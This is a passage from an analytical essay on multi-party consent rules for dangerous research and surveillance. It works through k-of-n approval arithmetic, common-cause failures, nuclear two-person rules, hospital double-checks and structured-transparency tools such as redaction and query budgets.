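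Experiments also provide evidence that people fall victim to the unilateralist's curse. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. Some experiments used imagined scenarios and others used economic games. Participants often imposed a risky event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. Reluctance to be solely responsible for a bad outcome made them less likely to do this when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. The experiments concern people who can impose an event, but approvers might feel the same reluctance. If so, a small panel of named people could be more cautious than its formal voting rule suggests.

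### Choosing *k* and *n*

Under a k-of-n rule, a project goes ahead if at least *k* of the *n* approvers consent. If each consents with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of approval is

*the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × qʲ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ*

where *C*(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* approvers from *n*. For approvers who are wrong 10 per cent of the time, *q* is 0.1 when the project is bad and 0.9 when it is good.

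If three approvers each misjudge projects 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, a unanimity rule lets through only 0.1 per cent of bad projects, because all three must be wrong. But it also blocks 27 per cent of good projects, because all three must be right for one to pass. Requiring only two of the three to approve lets through 2.8 per cent of bad projects and blocks 2.8 per cent of good ones.

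| Consents needed | Bad projects approved | Good projects blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41.0% |

With three approvers, requiring two consents and requiring all three give different results only when exactly two approvers consent. This happens with 24.3 per cent of good projects and 2.7 per cent of bad ones, a ratio of nine to one. If good and bad projects are equally common, requiring the third consent is worthwhile only if approving a bad project does more than nine times as much harm as blocking a good one. If only one project in a hundred is bad, approving it must do about 900 times as much harm. A project that might release a pandemic could easily meet that threshold, but most research would not.

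A designer who wants more safety can often do better by adding approvers than by requiring unanimity. Requiring four of five approvals lets through about half as many bad projects as requiring three of three, and blocks fewer than a third as many good ones. All these figures assume that the approvers err independently. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90 per cent of people take their opinion from the same guru, so that a majority vote would only record the guru's judgement.

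### A simulation of veto power

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) try to model the effect of a veto in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*. They want universities, funders and others to have the power to block military uses of AI research, and they argue that ethics reviews achieve little without it. Their simulation compares no governance, ethics reviews alone, and ethics reviews with a veto. They conclude that a veto makes responsibility enforceable and keeps restraint at a higher level.

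Sahoo and colleagues call their simulation a toy model, and anyone can reproduce its main steps by hand. In a chain of *n* institutions, the enforceable share of responsibility is 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ÷ *n*. The 0.95 represents each institution's chance of coordinating with the others, and dividing by *n* represents how the institutions spread the blame. For the default chain of six, this gives about 0.13. With a veto, they set the figure to 1.

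Each institution then chooses a level of restraint, *r*, between 0 and 1. If its competitors' average restraint is *s*, its payoff without a veto is

*0.8 × (1 − r) × s + 0.3r − 0.6r²*

The three terms represent the funding the institution can win by being less restrained, the prestige it gains from restraint, and the cost of restraint. The institution does best by choosing *r* = (0.3 − 0.8*s*) ÷ 1.2. When all the institutions follow this rule and end up at the same level, that level is 0.15. With a veto, restraint is instead whatever level the person running the model enters.

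Harm, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 100 × (1 − documentation × enforceability × restraint), where documentation measures how thorough the ethics review is. With perfect documentation and no veto, harm is 98. With a veto and restraint set at 0.9, it is 10. Lowering restraint to 0.5 with the veto still in place would raise harm to 50.

The veto's large benefit therefore depends on assuming both that it makes responsibility fully enforceable and that everyone obeys it. If a veto raised enforceability to 1 but left restraint at 0.15, harm would be 85. If it raised restraint to 0.9 but left enforceability at 0.13, harm would be 88. The part of the model without a veto is more informative because its low level of restraint follows from the assumed incentives, although different coefficients would change that level.

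The model cannot help decide how many parties should hold a veto. It includes no good projects that a veto might block, and it assumes that approvers never make mistakes. It lists a cost of enforced governance among its parameters, but the published equations for restraint and harm do not use it. The model also exempts the veto from the diffusion of responsibility that weakens everything else in it. Elsewhere in the paper, Sahoo and colleagues suggest a veto committee of eight people. If those eight were treated as another chain, the formula would give an enforceability of 0.09, which is lower than for the original six institutions. They acknowledge that hostile actors might capture a veto and call for research on real veto decisions, which would be much better evidence than the model.

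### Consent to monitoring works the other way

Giving more parties a veto over a risky project adds caution, but when the veto is over monitoring, the same change can stop the authorities from investigating a real plotter as well as prevent unjustified searches.

The example system in the previous section flags 8 million innocent people and 7,992 of the world's 8,000 plotters. Suppose three approvers examine every flag before anyone investigates, and each approver is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

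| Consents needed | Innocent people investigated | Innocent people per plotter caught | Plotters missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 million | 1,000 | 8 |
| 1 of 3 | 2.2 million | 270 | 16 |
| 2 of 3 | 224,000 | 29 | 232 |
| 3 of 3 | 8,000 | 1.4 | 2,174 |

Requiring unanimity protects the innocent extremely well, but if each missed plotter could kill a million people, about 2.2 billion would die, well above Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization. The two-of-three rule would keep deaths from that technology to 232 million. However, that rule would fail against a technology that let each plotter kill 10 million people, which the system could have withstood with no approvers.

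A designer can avoid some of this conflict by using different rules for different decisions. Bostrom says his argument supports surveillance only for suppressing activities that a very large supermajority of the population strongly disapproves of. This suggests that deciding *what* the system may look for should require broad agreement, perhaps near unanimity, because that decision is rare and would be the obvious way to turn the system against dissidents. A lower threshold could then apply to individual alerts. Approvers would have to be able to tell whether an alert fell within the agreed purpose. Otherwise, officials could get around the stricter rule by describing a political meeting as a weapons workshop.

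### When approvers do not answer

An approver who is asleep, ill or unreachable has the same effect as one who refuses. If each of five approvers answers in time with probability 0.95, all five will answer 77 per cent of the time. At least four will answer 97.7 per cent of the time, and at least three 99.9 per cent.

Those figures account only for whether approvers answer. If each approver who answers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a genuine alert, then each approver has an 85.5 per cent chance of answering and consenting. A five-of-five rule would then approve a genuine alert only 46 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 98 per cent for a three-of-five rule.

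The rule also determines how many people an enemy has to corrupt. Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, *k* dishonest approvers can permit anything, and *n* − *k* + 1 can block anything. With five-of-five, someone who wanted to abuse a surveillance system would have to corrupt all five approvers, while someone who wanted to block its use would have to corrupt only one. With three-of-five, either one would have to corrupt three. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so a designer who keeps *n* fixed can make abuse harder only by making obstruction easier.

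### A jury of 100 citizens

Bostrom suggests a citizen panel in which 10 votes out of 100 are enough to send a suspicious feed to the authorities. The same formula applies to this 10-of-100 rule.

If each citizen has a 5 per cent chance of finding a feed suspicious, the panel forwards it about 3 per cent of the time. This rises to 55 per cent if the chance is 10 per cent, and to 99.8 per cent if it is 20 per cent. The panel is thus good at distinguishing feeds that one person in twenty finds suspicious from those that one in five does. But it can expose somebody whom 90 per cent of the panel consider harmless, because 91 people must agree that there is nothing to investigate before a feed is blocked.

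Suppose that a tenth of the population belongs to a hostile bloc whose members vote to investigate every feed that shows a particular minority. Removing faces and names might not prevent this, because clothing, language or a place of worship could still identify the group. The bloc would have about 10 members on an average panel. Even if nobody else saw anything wrong, the panel would forward the feed 55 per cent of the time. If 5 per cent of everyone else found it suspicious, the panel would forward it 93 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent if there were no bloc.

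The same bloc could use the panel to persecute people much more easily than to protect plotters. If its members always voted against investigating, a feed that 20 per cent of other citizens found suspicious would still go forward 99 per cent of the time.

Raising the threshold to 20 votes would cut the hostile bloc's chance of succeeding alone to about 0.2 per cent. But the panel would then miss 46 per cent of plots whose feeds 20 per cent of ordinary citizens found suspicious. A designer could instead keep the threshold at 10 and have a second, smaller panel examine the reasons for each vote, though this would add delay.

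### Deadlock and favours

The discussion so far assumes that approvers are honest but sometimes make mistakes. Real approvers also have their own interests, and a veto lets them demand something in return for their approval.

Bostrom warns that holdouts and domestic opposition can delay international agreements for decades, and that by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Suppose each of five governments were willing to agree 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All five would be willing at once about 33 per cent of the time, while at least four would be willing about 74 per cent of the time.

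If approval must be unanimous, a proposer has to convince the party with the lowest opinion of the project. *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (2024) reaches this result in a model where the proposer chooses what to investigate and report, and the project goes ahead only if the proposer and every other party agree. A sceptical party can be useful because it may force the proposer to produce better evidence. But a party may be reluctant for reasons that no evidence about safety would change, and may then ask for money, trade concessions or support in an unrelated dispute.

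Requiring fewer approvals reduces each approver's bargaining power, because the proposer can go to someone else. It can also lead to contests over undecided approvers. If two of three must approve, and one is in favour and one against, both sides have reason to court the third. *Bystander on the Fence* (2026) studies a comparable situation in trade policy, where two hostile countries bid for the support of a third. How much the third country can demand from one side depends partly on what the other offers. An undecided approver might similarly benefit from staying undecided, whatever the project's merits.

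Another way to limit obstruction is to require a minimum level of support for a veto. In *Programmable Participatory Governance* (2026), a design for citizen decision-making, members of the public can overturn a decision after officials have carried it out, but only if enough of them join in. This is meant to make decisions reversible without letting a small minority obstruct them. Such a veto could suit a local spending plan, but not the release of a pathogen, which nobody can undo.

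Appeals can also resolve a deadlock, but they make it more likely that a bad project is approved. Sahoo and colleagues would let researchers appeal against a veto and have the committee reconsider every veto annually. Suppose a new, independent two-of-three panel hears each appeal. One appeal cuts the chance of blocking a good project from 2.8 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent, but nearly doubles the chance of approving a bad one, to 5.5 per cent. If a new panel considered the same bad project every year for ten years, the project would have a 25 per cent chance of being approved. Repeated applications bring back the unilateralist's curse, because approval by any one panel is enough. To prevent this, the rules could require new evidence before each review, or more votes to overturn a refusal than to grant consent in the first place.

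### Deadlines and emergencies

A dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, so a consent rule must state what happens if the approvers do not decide in time.

Sahoo and colleagues propose a veto committee that has 30 days to decide whether a university may accept a defence grant. If the committee doesn't decide in time, the university may accept the grant. Their sample charter requires five of eight votes to impose a veto. If all eight members vote and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the committee allows 0.5 per cent of bad projects. If two members are absent, a veto needs five of the remaining six votes, and the figure rises to 11 per cent. Anyone who wanted a doubtful project approved would benefit from keeping members away.

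If a project could cause a catastrophe, a party's failure to reply should normally count as refusal, because most projects can wait. The difficult exceptions are projects that address a danger already under way, such as work on a vaccine during a pandemic.

Monitoring has no safe default for when an approver doesn't respond. If silence counts as refusal, a plotter can stop the monitoring by disrupting the approvers' communications, but if it counts as permission, a corrupt official can disrupt them to gain access. Enforcing approval in hardware could make the problem worse, because if chips physically would not run without enough signatures, nobody could improvise when an approver was missing.

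A limited override is probably better than either default. For instance, two of five approvers could authorize monitoring of one district for 48 hours, after which it would stop unless a third agreed. If each approver had a 50 per cent chance of responding within the hour, at least two would respond 81 per cent of the time, at least three 50 per cent, and all five only 3 per cent.

The override would also be easier to abuse. If all five approvers respond and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a two-of-five rule grants an unjustified request 8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent for three-of-five. An official who declared ten false emergencies would have a 57 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the approvers judged each one independently. The scheme would therefore need to limit how often anyone could invoke the override and stop officials from renewing it by declaring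 the same emergency again.

Governments have faced a version of this problem with nuclear weapons. Bostrom cites Ellsberg's claim that for a significant part of the Cold War, American leaders delegated the authority to launch these weapons several levels down the chain of command. Even more officers were physically able to launch them without the authority. Delegation lets a country retaliate when nobody can reach its leaders, but each additional officer who can launch increases the risk that someone will wrongly decide that the war has begun.

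## Choosing parties that do not fail together

Requiring several consents adds safety only if the approvers make different mistakes. If three approvers are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, a unanimity rule lets through only 0.1 per cent of bad projects. But suppose that in one case in five all three share a single judgement, perhaps because they have read the same flawed risk assessment. In those cases they amount to one approver, who is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The chance of a unanimous wrong approval becomes

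*0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0208*

or about 2.1 per cent, roughly 20 times as high. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one cause makes several supposedly separate checks fail together. Adding approvers does very little about it.

| Cases in which all approvers share one judgement | Bad projects approved, 3 of 3 | Bad projects approved, 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
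| 1 in 5 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 2 | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If approvers share a judgement in a fifth of cases, adding more of them cannot bring the failure rate below 2 per cent. Halving that share would lower the rate to 1.1 per cent with only three approvers.

Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) write that some programme managers believe a redundant component cuts the chance of failure in half. They point out that this requires the components to fail independently, which they rarely do, although a spare usually reduces the risk somewhat. Yellman (2006), drawing on the service record of airliner engines, distinguishes failures that set off other failures from failures with a common external cause. Both kinds can affect a panel. A respected chair who speaks first may sway everyone else, and a forged laboratory report may mislead people who have never met. Secret, simultaneous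 votes would keep the chair from swaying the other members but would not stop a forged report from misleading them.

### What has to be separate

If all the approvers read only the applicant's summary, they rely on a single source of information, however many of them there are. At least one should be able to inspect the raw data or commission a test. Using separate sources conflicts somewhat with the advice to pool information as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse, but a panel can do both if each member records a judgement before the discussion and votes again after it.

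Shared funding or a shared appointer gives someone outside the panel influence over several members at once. A ministry that funds three approvers can threaten all three budgets, and a president who appoints them all can choose people with the same opinion. Staggered terms help only if different people make the appointments, because a president who stays in office long enough will fill every seat.

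Parties that share technology can fail together, and this risk is easy to overlook. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, describes a DC-10 airliner whose three hydraulic lines all ran through one part of the fuselage, so a single accident destroyed them all. Similarly, approvers who sign with the same software are all exposed to its flaws. Paté‐Cornell and colleagues note that identical parts save the most on design costs but are exposed to the same design errors, so a designer has to pay extra for variety.

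The same problem affects emergency access to a monitoring system. The 99.9 per cent chance that at least three of five approvers will answer in time holds only if their absences are unrelated. If each is still absent 5 per cent of the time, but only when a network that all five use is down, the chance drops to 95 per cent.

Motives are the hardest thing to separate. A university, its funder and a company that hopes to license the results may have different staff, data and computers, but all three may want the experiment to go ahead.

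No panel can be completely independent, because its members live in the same period and have learned much the same science. A second panel of weapons physicists in 1954 might well have repeated the mistake about lithium that led the first to underestimate the yield of the Castle Bravo nuclear test.

### What nuclear weapons controls show

People who handle nuclear weapons routinely follow a two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone in a position to cause a catastrophe. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, adds that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. Permissive action links, the locks on the weapons, apply the same idea in hardware.

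Two-person rules protect against one person who is malicious, unstable or mistaken. They protect much less against a bad order, because the two people usually serve in the same force and answer to the same commanders. They also do not limit how many pairs can act, which matters if leaders delegate launch authority as widely as American leaders reportedly did in the Cold War. Suppose two officers at each of ten bases can launch together, and each officer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly agreeing in a crisis. If the officers judge independently, each pair has a 1 per cent chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one of the ten pairs does so is 9.6 per cent, almost as high as for a single officer acting alone.

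Bostrom notes that the leaders of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's "nuclear briefcases", known as Chegets. He does not say whether they could have launched any weapons. But anyone who had counted on the briefcases being under separate control would have been relying on the loyalty of a small leadership, part of which had joined the plot.

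Honest approvers can also fail together if someone coerces them at the same time. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes a 2004 robbery at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Only two managers working together could open the vault, so the thieves took both managers' families hostage and left with £26 million. Neither manager was corrupt, so background checks would not have helped. Approvers would be harder to coerce at the same time if they lived in different countries or if their names were secret, though secrecy would make it difficult for the public to hold them to account.

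Security planners tend to discount collusion among insiders. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey in which most nuclear security experts thought a single insider was a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders working together. Such conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of cases in one database of crimes.

### Can more guards mean less security?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could backfire through common-cause failures (which he calls common-mode errors), shirking, and overconfidence.

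Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's illustration of common-mode errors. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying when the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures are destructive in this way. If failures are rare, separate failures will seldom stop every engine on a plane with more than one, so almost all the crash risk comes from destructive failures. A plane with two engines is then about 0.8 times as likely to crash as a plane with one, and a plane with three is about 1.2 times as likely, because each engine adds another chance of a fire. Sagan says Boeing used this type of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

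An extra guard adds danger if he might be working for the attackers. Bunn and Sagan report that guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts in one database of guarded non-nuclear sites. Adding approvers to a panel that reviews dangerous research carries a similar risk, because each one who sees how to make a pathogen could leak the method.

Shirking occurs when people take less care because they expect somebody else to do the work. Norman suspects that this is partly why more than 100 reviewers failed to notice the upside-down switches that apparently caused NASA's Genesis spacecraft to crash. A better documented case is that of Nidal Hasan, a US Army major who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Before the shooting, the San Diego and Washington offices of an FBI-led counterterrorism task force knew that he was writing to a suspected terrorist. Neither office was monitoring the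 messages, and each thought the other was.

Sagan's main example of overconfidence is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber O-rings. The second was a backup for the first, but cold weakened both. On the cold night before the launch, four senior managers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, at first supported postponing it. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup ring. Others attribute the decision to pressure to launch or, like the sociologist Diane Vaughan, to an engineering culture that had come to treat known risks as acceptable. Sagan's account is compatible with these explanations, but it is the most direct warning for designers of approval rules, because a laboratory that believes a panel will catch anything dangerous may propose more dangerous work.

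Bunn agrees that guards affect one another's performance but says there is no public data on how much. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. The force's overall effectiveness peaks at 84 per cent with two guards, then falls to 56 per cent with five and zero with six. Bunn changes the model so that each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting from it. Overall effectiveness then peaks at about 92 per cent with five guards and declines only slowly afterwards. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100 per cent and stays there as many more guards are added.

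He finds the multiplying version more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, which their managers evidently do not think useless. Larger forces also have advantages that Sagan leaves out. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to lose. A traitor who would be disastrous in a force of five may not matter in a force of twenty. A very small force may also have too few people to operate a two-person rule.

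Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer. Infiltration by insiders made security fall after an initial rise, and shirking made the fall worse. Overconfidence alone did not cause a reversal, but it left the system more exposed to infiltration. In an earlier version of the model, Ghaffarzadegan held the capacity to supervise guards fixed while the number of guards grew, so some deterioration followed from the assumptions. The simulation is still a useful reminder that somebody has to vet and supervise each new approver.

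### Does a second checker catch errors?

Many hospitals require a second nurse to confirm a medicine before the first one gives it to a patient. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. The nurses nearly always double-checked when they were required to, but the checks were rarely independent. Most were "primed", meaning that the second nurse already knew what the first had concluded. Primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a check by one nurse. The average double-check took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

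Because Westbrook and colleagues observed ordinary practice, the nurses who checked alone may have differed in other ways from those who checked in pairs. Independent checks were also too rare for the study to show how well they can work. Other research is inconclusive. The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found 13 studies, three of them good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses complied. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the second nurse prevented about 29% of the errors that would have reached a patient.

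Experiments give somewhat better results. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), nurses worked through a simulated case alone or in pairs. The pairs found more errors but still missed many. Emergency doctors may gain more from checking each other's work. *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* (Bejaimal and Cheung, 2018) summarizes a randomized trial in which pairs of doctors reviewed each other's cases at set times. Adverse events fell significantly, mainly because there were fewer near misses.

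How people carry out the check seems to matter a great deal. *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, from the patient-safety organization ECRI, cites a simulation in which a second nurse with a checklist caught 15 per cent of cases where the medicine was about to go to the wrong patient. When the checklist specifically told the nurse to verify the patient's identity, the figure was 80 per cent. Without such help, people skip steps. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check.

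Approvers will probably do worse than nurses, who can compare a label with a prescription, because approvers must judge dangers that may have no precedent. The hospital findings still suggest some simple precautions. Each approver should vote without knowing how the others voted, and should have to answer specific questions, such as whether the organism could survive outside the laboratory. All approvers should answer the same questions. Giving each a different one might save time, but only one person would then examine each danger, and the panel would lose the redundancy it was meant to provide.

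### Approvers with different motives

Nielsen asks whether a surveillance system could protect people from catastrophe while leaving them at least as free as they are now. He calls such a system "provably beneficial surveillance", though he means very strong safeguards rather than a literal proof. He observes that most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight, rarely delegate work to actors with different motives, and often face no effective competition. He finds this encouraging because it means designers have hardly tried some of the obvious ways to reduce abuse.

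One arrangement might have the police propose a search, a civil liberties body rule on whether it falls within the agreed purpose, and a foreign government confirm that the target is not simply a political opponent. Each would have its own reason to object to a different kind of abuse, so a bribe or national panic that swayed one of them might not sway the others. However, these differences would also slow honest agreement, and a civil liberties body that opposed all surveillance would veto every search.

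Competition is harder to arrange. Approving bodies would have a reason to be lenient if laboratories could choose among them, and monitors would have a reason to raise false alarms if they were rewarded for each suspect they found. Nielsen notes that surveillance tends toward monopoly more than computing does. Rival monitors would also each need a copy of the data, which gives thieves more places to steal it. Competition looks more promising among auditors, who could earn a fee for each proven fault that the operator and the other auditors had missed.

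### Who appoints the approvers

Independence also depends on who may choose the approvers and whom they are meant to represent. Bostrom says little about either question. He writes that the capacity for global governance he argues for need not include the ability to stabilize the world "using only fully legitimate means". Approvers the public considers illegitimate could satisfy his argument, but they would be a weak defence against despotism.

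Experts are the obvious candidates, but people have long objected to giving them this power. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the US Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, complained of the power of a few designated experts "to declare some topics off-limits". Nielsen is also uneasy that technological fixes for technological dangers tend to shift power to the people who understand the technology.

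Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp take the objection further in *Democratising Risk* (2021), arguing that a small, unrepresentative group with unusual moral beliefs has dominated the study of existential risk, and that a subject affecting all of humanity needs wider participation. One of their targets is Bostrom's paper, which they describe as arguing for extreme surveillance that an authoritarian state might take over. Some readers replied that this description was misleading because Bostrom hedges his conclusions and discusses the dangers. Others thought the hedges mattered less than how policymakers would read the paper, which appeared in a policy journal and opened with a box of policy implications. One critic thought a few sentences on the possible harms were far too little, and wanted Bostrom to engage with the history of totalitarian surveillance.

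Cremer and Kemp may be right about panels even if they are unfair to Bostrom. Specialists in catastrophic risk are likely to have read the same papers, and may depend on the same few funders. Adding people from outside the field could therefore improve a panel's judgement as well as its legitimacy. Suppose a panel has three experts who are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, and who share a judgement in a fifth of cases and judge independently in the rest. If approval must be unanimous, they approve 2.1 per cent of bad projects and block 24 per cent of good ones. If one of them is replaced by an outsider who is wrong twice as often, but for unrelated reasons, the panel approves only 0.6 per cent of bad projects but blocks 34 per cent of good ones. That trade-off would be worthwhile for research that could start a pandemic, but not for most other work.

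Representation is another problem, because the people harmed by an accident may live far from those who would profit from the project. An elected government represents its own voters, but a pathogen can cross borders. Some seats could go to states that would bear the risk without sharing the benefits, although their governments might use a veto to bargain for concessions. Choosing citizens by lot, as in Bostrom's variant with 100 random reviewers, prevents politicians from packing the panel, but it gives more power to whoever writes the briefing that all the citizens read.

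### Signs that independence has gone

If approvers never disagree, they may not be independent. Three independent approvers who are each wrong 10 per cent of the time should disagree on 27 per cent of cases, so ten unanimous decisions in a row would happen only about 4 per cent of the time. But this inference depends on how accurate the approvers are. If each were wrong just 1 per cent of the time, the probability of ten unanimous decisions in a row would be 74 per cent. Unanimity may also mean that applicants withdraw doubtful projects before anyone votes.

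Partial dependence is much harder to detect by counting how often approvers disagree. Approvers who rely on a shared judgement in one case in five, and decide independently in the rest, would still disagree on about 22 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent if they were always independent. Telling these rates apart reliably would take several hundred decisions, and a panel that reviews only the most dangerous projects may never make that many.

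Test cases with deliberate faults are more informative because the organizers know the right answer. If a second approver misses about 10 per cent of all faults and is independent of the first, they should also miss about 10 per cent of the faults that the first misses. If the two share a judgement in a fifth of cases, that figure rises to 28 per cent. The organizers can also look at which faults both miss to find out what the approvers have in common.

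*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cautions that a record of a completed check does not show that the second nurse checked independently or was paying attention. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and a belief that the risk is low among the reasons nurses skip checks. Approvers who face the same conditions may also start to sign without looking. Signs of this would include very short review times, several opinions that repeat the same phrases, and a growing number of reckless proposals from applicants who assume the panel will stop anything truly dangerous.

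Tracing each approver's evidence back to its origin may be the most useful exercise. If three members of a three-of-five panel rely entirely on one database, they will vote together and decide every case, and the panel will approve 10 per cent of bad projects instead of the 0.9 per cent expected if all five erred independently. Until somebody finds a second source of data, the panel could require four votes, so that the three need support from at least one of the other two. That would cut wrong approvals to 1.9 per cent and raise the share of good projects blocked only from 10 to 10.9 per cent.

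## Giving each party only the information it needs

Approvers who examine the evidence themselves are less likely to repeat one another's mistakes, but anyone who sees the evidence could misuse it. In a 2018 talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference in San Francisco, Ben Garfinkel used a bag search to argue that security and privacy conflict less than people assume. A police officer who opens a bag to check for a bomb also sees everything else in it, some of which may be very personal, but if she leaves it shut, she learns nothing. With a bomb-sniffing dog, she can leave the bag shut unless the dog barks. If the dog were perfectly accurate, she would learn only whether the bag contained a bomb.

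The dog also makes the officer easier to hold to account. The owner of the belongings can see that the officer used a dog and hear whether it barked, so the officer would find it hard to lie about the result. But real dogs make mistakes, and each false bark exposes an innocent person's belongings.

The dog is a simple example of structured transparency, which Bostrom recommends as a safeguard for surveillance. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines it as enforcing agreed standards about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it. The paper credits the engineer Eric Drexler with the name. The practice is much older. In a secret ballot, for example, officials can announce the total without learning how anyone voted.

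### Copying, bundling and oversight

Trask and colleagues trace the difficulty of sharing information safely to three problems, two of which concern the information itself. The *copy problem* is that people who receive information can usually keep it, pass it on or use it for something else. The *bundling problem* is that a useful fact often comes attached to other facts. A barman who checks a customer's age on her driving licence also sees her name and address. If she showed him only a cut-out of her date of birth, he would have no reason to believe it.

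A trusted overseer could hold all the information and release only the relevant parts. But the overseer would then know more than anyone else, and somebody would have to watch the overseer, which is called the *recursive oversight problem*. Trask and colleagues think that digital tools can greatly reduce the bundling and oversight problems, but that nothing can completely solve the copy problem. Withholding information is therefore safer than relying on people not to misuse it.

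They divide the task of controlling information into five components and illustrate them with a letter. The table also shows how each one applies to the bag search.

| Component | What it provides | In a letter | In a bag search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | The envelope | The dog checks the bag while it stays shut |
| Output privacy | The recipient cannot work back from the result to other private facts | Leaving sensitive details out | A bark indicates explosives and nothing else |
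| Input verification | The recipient can confirm where the information came from | The signature | The officer watches the dog sniff this bag |
| Output verification | Someone can check that the processing was correct | The wax seal | Trainers test the dog on bags they have packed |
| Flow governance | The parties concerned control who may change the arrangement | A safe with a combination lock | The law limits what police may train dogs to find |

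Output privacy is easy to overlook because individually harmless answers can reveal private information when combined. Suppose a system reports that 3 of a laboratory's 40 staff have ordered a certain toxin, and then that 2 of the 39 staff other than Dr Lee have. Anyone who sees both answers knows that Dr Lee ordered it. Differential privacy limits this risk, usually by adding a small random error to each answer. It works well for statistics about a population, but not for finding someone who is planning an attack, because that answer has to identify a person.

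A rule requiring several parties' consent is a form of flow governance. Trask and colleagues compare it to a safety-deposit box with several keys. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) suggests that outside researchers might examine especially sensitive AI models only when several parties approve. The parties should also have to approve changes to a system. Otherwise, officials could get approval for software that detects explosives and later update it to detect banned books.

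### Limiting what investigators can ask

*Security without Dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) describes several controls that a designer could combine, including redaction, which withholds names and other identifying details until somebody has permission to see them. American police used a form of redaction after a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019. According to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a magistrate issued a warrant for anonymized location records from Google. The records covered every phone within 150 metres of the credit union from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. Officers narrowed the list, obtained two hours of movements for the remaining phones, and narrowed it again. Google then identified three people, including Okello Chatrie, who later pleaded guilty.

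Redaction gave the other phone users only limited protection, since a location trail that ends at a house may reveal whose phone it is. The magistrate also approved the whole process at the start and let the officers decide who stayed on the list. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that people keep their constitutional expectation of privacy even if they opt in to Google's location history (Associated Press, *Supreme Court rules constitutional privacy protections apply to cellphone users location history*, 2026). It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether this search was lawful.

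A *query budget* limits how much investigators can look up. If they could examine 1,000 people a day, they could cover at most 365,000 a year, far too few to monitor a large country. The budget has to count people rather than queries, because a single query could return everyone's records. The budget would also restrict legitimate work. The example system in an earlier section flagged 8 million innocent people, and at 1,000 a day investigators would need about 22 years to check them all.

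*Query filters* block certain kinds of question. Investigators might be allowed to ask who has bought a suspicious combination of laboratory supplies, but not who attended a protest. Some questions are harder to classify, such as who visited a certain house last Sunday.

*Time windows* restrict when people can see data. A system might show investigators the last 90 days of purchases and seal anything older, or it might let overseers read the details of an operation only after it has ended. A short window keeps older records private, but it could hide the early steps of a plot that takes a year.

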